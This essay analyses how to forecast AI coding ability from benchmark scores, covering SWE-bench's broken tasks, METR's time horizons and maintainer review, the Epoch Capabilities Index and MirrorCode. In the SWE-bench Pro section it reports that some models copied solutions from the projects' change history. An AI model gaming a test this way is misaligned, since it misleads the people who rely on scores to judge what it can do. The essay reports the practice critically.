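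The faults include strict tests and missing requirements, which SWE-bench Verified also has, and misleading instructions. In one task, the description shows a single space at the start of a line of text but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

The best model could score 80.3% even if about 30% of the tasks are broken, because models can pass some broken tasks. OpenAI's count of broken tasks includes those whose tests are so lenient that an incomplete solution passes.

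But lenient tests don't seem to explain the whole excess. A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 tasks and failed 144. If 200 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 56 of them. The agent review identified lenient tests as the problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, which leaves at least 26 others. By the engineers' higher counts, the model passed at least 105 broken tasks. Lenient tests were the most common complaint in about 69 tasks, which leaves at least 36. The engineers often found several faults in the same task, so lenient tests may also account for some of the remaining passes. For the rest, the model must have guessed the unstated requirement or had access to the answer.

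The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from projects' change history. The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index for this reason in mid-June 2026, before OpenAI published its audit. The replacement, a benchmark called DeepSWE, raised GPT-5.5 in Codex from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at 73.

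Scale AI released a second version with 642 validated public tasks on 22 September, according to the software vendor Morph. That is 89 fewer than in the first version, where OpenAI's lower count of broken tasks was 200. Unless Scale AI repaired or replaced many of those, the new version still contains tasks that OpenAI considers broken.

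## How inspecting the tasks changes a forecast

A forecaster can predict a benchmark's headline score fairly well without reading the tasks. Faulty tests, contamination and new scaffolds do little harm to that forecast as long as they keep affecting scores as they have in the past. They do more harm to a forecast of what models will be able to do, because that forecast also depends on what the tasks are.

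### Forecasting the score

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast the best SWE-bench Verified score for January 2026. Besides past scores, their method needs only models' release dates and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a larger gap in rating means that the stronger side wins more often. The forecast has two steps:

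1. Fit a straight line to the Elo ratings of the best models by release date, and extend it to the target date.
2. Convert the predicted Elo rating into a benchmark score with an S-curve, `score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × Elo + b))`, where `a` and `b` come from past results.

The curve is steepest at 50% and flattens out towards 100%, so the method assumes that a good enough model could solve every task.

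Pimpale and colleagues chose this method after testing six methods on 38 older models, each time fitting the curves to earlier models and predicting later ones. The chosen method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points. A version that replaced Elo with a summary of other benchmark scores did slightly better, at 8.2 points, but those scores weren't available for all the leading models.

They made two forecasts because a model's score depends so much on its scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in their own simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. For January 2026, they predicted a score of 54% with a simple scaffold and a best reported score of 87%.

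The best score at that point was 80.9%, so the second forecast was about six points, or 30 tasks, too high. That is a good result compared with a forecast of no progress beyond 62.2%, which would have been 19 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues also expected the best score to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

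But the method doesn't depend on what the tasks ask for. If the 500 tasks had been month-long projects with the same past scores, the forecast would still have been 87%. The method's success is evidence that scores follow a fairly smooth trend, but it doesn't show what a model that scores 87% can do.

The forecast could also have come true for the wrong reasons. If OpenAI's audit was right about the 82 flawed tasks, a model could reach 87% only by passing at least 17 of them.

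### How time ratings change a trend

A time horizon is closer to a measure of ability because it expresses performance as a length of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the version that METR uses. For each model they fit the curve

`P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))`

where `t` is the time a person needs for the task and `β` sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is `h`, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

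On METR's own 170 tasks, most of which have measured human completion times, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. For models from 2024 alone, the doubling time was 143 days. The same method gave a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the time ratings explain much of the difference. They had only the reviewers' four time brackets for SWE-bench Verified, so they assigned each task the geometric mean of its bracket's two ends. They counted every task rated under 15 minutes as taking 3.9 minutes. METR had engineers do four of these tasks, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. Two tasks from the 1-to-4-hour bracket took between two and three hours each, close to the assumed two hours.

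Underrating only the short tasks makes progress look too fast. Weak models solve mostly short tasks, so their horizons come out much too low, while those of stronger models depend more on the longer tasks, where the ratings seem about right. The effect is large between Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1:

| | METR's own tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.83 minutes |
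| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |
| Growth | about 6 times | about 62 times |

A rough correction removes most of the discrepancy. The four timed short tasks took 8.4 times as long as assumed, and the two long ones took 1.1 times as long. Multiplying the models' horizons by these factors gives 7 minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 56 minutes for o1, about an eightfold increase.

This is inconclusive because six tasks are very few and METR didn't time anyone on tasks in the middle bracket, where o1's horizon falls. Claude 3 Opus's horizon is also shorter than the length assumed for any task, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the data. The model results came from the public SWE-bench submissions, so better scaffolds may account for some of the growth.

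The reviewers may have been right, because they were imagining an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, whereas METR timed contractors who were new to it. In a separate check on METR's own pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, so a time horizon depends on whose completion times it uses.

The choice of doubling time has a huge effect on a forecast. A year contains 5.2 doublings of 70 days, which multiply the horizon by 37, and 2.6 doublings of 143 days, which multiply it by 5.9. Starting from a one-hour horizon:

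| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 70 days | 37 hours | about 1,380 hours |
| 143 days | 6 hours | 34 hours |

After two years, the faster trend reaches about eight months of full-time work and the slower one less than a week. Much of that gap may come from estimates of how long a five-line fix would take.

### Passing the tests and passing review

A time horizon still relies on the automatic tests to determine success. In its March 2026 study, METR instead had four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written pull requests. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote them for 95 of the benchmark's tasks.

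METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. It asked them to review as they normally would, except for ignoring missing tests, an exception that favoured the models. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became 50%.

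After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it the gap was 34.9 points. Across the three projects, the adjusted gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Some patches were rejected only because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

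The gap is well established for these models and projects, but it isn't a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The study is the best guide to how often a maintainer could merge a model's first attempt unchanged, which for these models is much less often than the score suggests.

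The evidence on growth is much weaker. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

A constant gap between the tests and maintainer review means that models reach a given standard later than their scores suggest, while slower growth under review would make the delay longer every year. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes under the tests and 8 minutes under maintainer review. Closing that gap takes 2.6 doublings, which is about a year if each takes 143 days, or six months if each takes 70. Both horizons use the reviewers' time brackets and are imprecise, but a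 forecaster has good reason to add some delay and much less reason to assume that it keeps growing.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old, and later models may write code that maintainers like better. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) provides some evidence about these models. Open-source maintainers wrote the grading criteria for this benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and other solutions get a weighted score. The best model in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. This can't be compared directly with METR's acceptance rates because the tasks differ and the score gives partial credit. But it suggests that meeting maintainers' standards on larger tasks is still difficult for the best models.

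### The case for headline scores

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, is more optimistic about benchmarks than many researchers. He argued on Epoch AI's podcast that a high score reliably shows that a model can do tasks like those in the benchmark, unless it was trained on the answers. On this view, a saturated benchmark is still useful, because learning that models can do a whole class of tasks removes a lot of uncertainty.

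Burnham would generalise a little further, because coding agents have proved useful for many jobs that don't closely resemble benchmark tasks, though this may be because AI companies train on far more kinds of tasks than outsiders can see. But Burnham also thinks people expect too much from benchmarks, and cited a comparison by Florian Brand, who co-wrote the SWE-bench analysis. AI that fixes bugs and adds small features has changed how software engineers work without automating the profession, and Brand expects something similar in other office jobs when models master the self-contained tasks in those jobs.

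This is a defence of benchmarks whose users know what the tasks are. It supports much the same conclusion about SWE-bench Verified that Brand and Denain drew from reading the tasks. However, the exception for models trained on the answers matters here because there are signs of contamination.

Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, said on the same podcast that it's hard to tell which tasks count as similar. In 2020, he would have expected AI that could answer half the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, to have a much larger effect on the economy than it did. Burnham replied that the benchmarks had still correctly indicated that something important was happening, and cited the enormous investment in AI as evidence. Both points seem right, but Adamczewski's matters more for a forecast of when something will happen.

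### Whether correlation makes up for narrow tasks

Another argument for headline scores is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If so, the narrowness of SWE-bench Verified might not matter much, because a rising score would be a sign of rising general ability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this correlation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes its method, which combines scores from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. The method gives each model a single number for its capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise once models reach that difficulty. An S-curve converts these three numbers into an expected score. A model far below a benchmark's difficulty scores near the level of guessing, and one far above it scores near 100%.

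Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare models that were never run on the same benchmark and can continue after any one benchmark saturates. This makes it better than SWE-bench Verified for following long trends. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. They acknowledge that reducing a model to one number is a simplification and that the index inherits most of the weaknesses of its benchmarks.

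Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the correlation. A general ability may underlie all the scores, a little like IQ in people. Or AI companies may work on many fields at once, for example by buying training data for each, so each new model improves at all of them. In the second case, a higher score on bug fixes would be little evidence of improvement in any kind of work the companies had neglected.

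Even if models had a general ability, the objection about narrow tasks would still partly hold, because two measures of performance can correlate even when their levels differ. Suppose maintainers accepted exactly half of the patches that pass the tests. Models with test scores of 40%, 60% and 80% would then have acceptance rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. The test scores would correlate perfectly with the acceptance rates but be twice as high.

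Most of the benchmarks use narrowly defined tasks, as Epoch AI notes, so a weakness at open-ended work might not show up in any of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Burnham and Kelly Hong tested whether AI could take over work at Epoch AI. Burnham and Hong gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI couldn't yet take over the work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard expected of an employee.

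A single number can also hide differences among the benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On the version of the index that uses only software benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

Harder tasks can also separate models that looked similar. Cognition compared six models on FrontierCode 2.0 and on version 1.1, whose reference solutions are on average much shorter. The models scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1 and between 23.9% and 45.5% on version 2.0, with SWE-2 falling from third to last. The correlation is therefore good evidence that a model improving on SWE-bench Verified is also improving at other things, but it is not good evidence of how well the model does them.

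### Tasks longer than the benchmark contains

So far, inspecting the tasks has mostly been a reason to expect less than the scores suggest, but it can also be a reason to expect more. SWE-bench Verified has so few long tasks that its scores would barely reflect a model's ability to do weeks of work.

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR and launched in June 2026, tests models on much longer tasks. A model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, using the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run. To solve a task, the model must write a version that produces exactly the same output as the original in every test, including hidden ones, which make up 34% of the tests on average. The model has no internet access, and the original program isn't available during grading, so the new version can't call it.

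One of the 25 programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Even two weeks is about 80 working hours, 20 times the four-hour threshold for SWE-bench Verified's longest time bracket. The best rebuilds failed one of 2,001 tests, so they don't strictly count as solving the task, but Epoch AI considers them nearly perfect.

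When The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* covered the new benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks. Stronger models have come out since, so 56% is probably no longer the most a model can score. Epoch AI warns against comparing scores on its current leaderboard with the earlier ones, because the leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

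Adamczewski, who led the work on MirrorCode, had expected its tasks to be very hard for AI, but models mastered many of the early ones while it was still in development. A forecaster who used the longest tasks in SWE-bench Verified to estimate the longest tasks models could do would have been far too pessimistic.

The human times in these results are estimates, and nobody has timed an engineer on the tasks. The programs are open source, so models have probably seen the code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some where they did show signs. Memorisation may therefore have helped, but it probably doesn't explain most of the results.

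MirrorCode tasks are also unusually well specified, because a model can run the original program at any time to check what its own version should do. Few software projects provide such a reference. The grading also doesn't measure whether anyone could maintain the code. A model can therefore complete weeks of precisely specified work and still write a ten-line fix that a maintainer would send back, so the gotree result doesn't conflict with METR's finding that maintainers reject many small patches.
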